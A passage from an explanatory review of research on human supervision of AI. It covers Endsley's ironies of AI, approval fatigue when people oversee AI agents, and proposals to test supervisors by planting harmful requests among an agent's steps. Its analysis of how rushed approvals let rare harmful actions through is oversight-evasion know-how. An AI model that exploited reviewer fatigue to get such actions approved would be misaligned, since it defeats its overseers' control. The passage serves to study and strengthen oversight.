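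### Five ironies of AI

Most of this research covers older systems, whose rules engineers wrote and could look up, but software that learns from data has no such list. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley argues that Bainbridge's problems also apply to AI, and adds five more that are specific to AI. The evidence for each of the five comes partly from work on AI and partly from older research or inference.

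| Irony | Evidence from AI | Older research or inference |
|---|---|---|
| AI is still not that intelligent | Errors by chatbots and machine vision up to 2023 | People will have to stay involved |
| The more intelligent and adaptive AI is, the less people understand it | Users formed wrong mental models that were hard to correct | Automation has often surprised its operators |
| The more capable AI is, the worse people compensate for its faults | A survey of Tesla drivers | Automation lowers awareness, and people judge their own awareness badly |
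| The more intelligent AI is, the harder its limits and biases are to see | Biased hiring and face-recognition systems | Advice anchors the judgement of the person who receives it |
| The more naturally AI communicates, the harder it is to judge its reliability | ChatGPT produced false stories on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation | Fluent answers hide the cues people use to judge a source |

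The first irony is the most dated, because Endsley was writing about the chatbots of early 2023. The other four do not depend on it and describe problems that grow as AI improves, so progress in AI does not solve them.

The second irony is a change from older automation. Suppose a tank controller learns from experience, and an update in March makes it switch to fast fill earlier on cold days. Tom's mental model of the controller is now out of date, although nothing on his screen has changed. If engineers had updated a conventional controller, they could have told him which rule they altered, but the engineers of a learning controller may not know what changed.

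The main evidence from AI in use on the third irony is a survey of Tesla drivers about Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed under the driver's supervision. Of these drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. The survey recorded only what drivers believed, so it can't show whether their awareness really improved. The ChatGPT result has a similar gap, because it measured what the chatbot wrote, while the irony is about whether readers can tell that it is wrong.

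Endsley recommends both explanations and transparency. An explanation of how the AI works helps people build a mental model, but they may have no time to study one while a situation is developing. A display of the AI's current state, confidence and next action is more useful then. She cites two meta-analyses for the benefits of transparency, but one of them, by van de Merwe and colleagues, is a review that did not pool effect sizes or cover trust. The nuclear experiments and the aviators' trial also justify more caution than she shows.

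### When the AI is a teammate or an agent

The National Academies say that when AI acts as a member of a team, each member, human or machine, needs an up-to-date model of the task, its teammates and its own abilities. The members' models have to agree on the parts of the work that overlap. Mismatches are likely because people and AI get their information from different sources and interpret it differently. The software in the aviators' trial, which estimated the pilot's workload, had a simple model of its teammate.

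The report relies heavily on research about human teams and earlier automation. It lists gaps in research, including whether an AI's awareness of its human teammates, or of its own limits, improves coordination. It also describes AI that works so fast, or on so much data, that nobody can step in before an error happens. Afterward, the supervisor can only switch the AI off or change how it behaves in future. A better display would not help with the first error, so somebody has to limit in advance what the AI can do.

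This problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, such as editing files, running programs or making payments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging each of the agent's steps. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission. After many harmless requests, people stop reading closely, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". Over time, people who delegate their work also lose the skill to judge it.

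Frequent approval requests put pressure on supervisors to review each one quickly. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, a supervisor who spends a minute on each request needs 3 hours and 20 minutes, while one who spends five seconds needs about 17 minutes. If only one request in 2,000 is harmful, or about one every ten days, the faster supervisor will seem to be doing the job just as well on most days.

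Some of this argument rests on studies of AI. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents relied on the agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues accept that such shortcuts can be practical. Other evidence comes from users' reports of tedium. The claim that agents reduce situational awareness relies mostly on Bainbridge, Endsley and other research on older automation. The mechanism is plausible because approving an agent's steps is close to the passive watching that Endsley and Kiris studied. But a developer can usually stop and read the code, whereas an operator cannot pause the tank while they think.

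The paper also warns that because developers often train AI on people's reactions to it, careless approvals could reinforce an agent's mistakes. To prevent these problems, it recommends that developers add deliberate pauses and displays that help users catch up, and that employers rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and maintain their skills. It is a position paper and does not test these measures on agents. The aviators' trial suggests that even a sensible addition to a display can backfire.

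*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 12 articles, concluded that people supervising an AI need the authority and ability to step in, as well as transparency about what it is doing. It cites an estimate that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they take over. Even a perfect explanation would come too late for such a driver if it were displayed ten seconds before a crash.

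The objection about outcomes applies to AI as well. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people and AI combined did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when the AI was not. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a person 85% and the two together 92%, adding the supervisor lowers average accuracy. The supervisor may still be worth having if he catches the disastrous errors, but a study of average accuracy would not show that.

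Endsley wants developers to test AI with the people who will supervise it, measure those people's awareness and trust, and repeat the tests whenever the AI changes. In an interview for the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she adds that the tests should examine how people and technology interact as well as look for software faults. For a coding agent, researchers could plant harmful requests among ordinary ones, record how many the supervisor blocks, and sometimes pause the work to ask the supervisor what the agent is doing and what it will do next. The harmful requests would have to be rare enough that supervisors did not expect them. If researchers planted one in every 200 requests, a supervisor who handled 200 a day would provide only one test of blocking each day.
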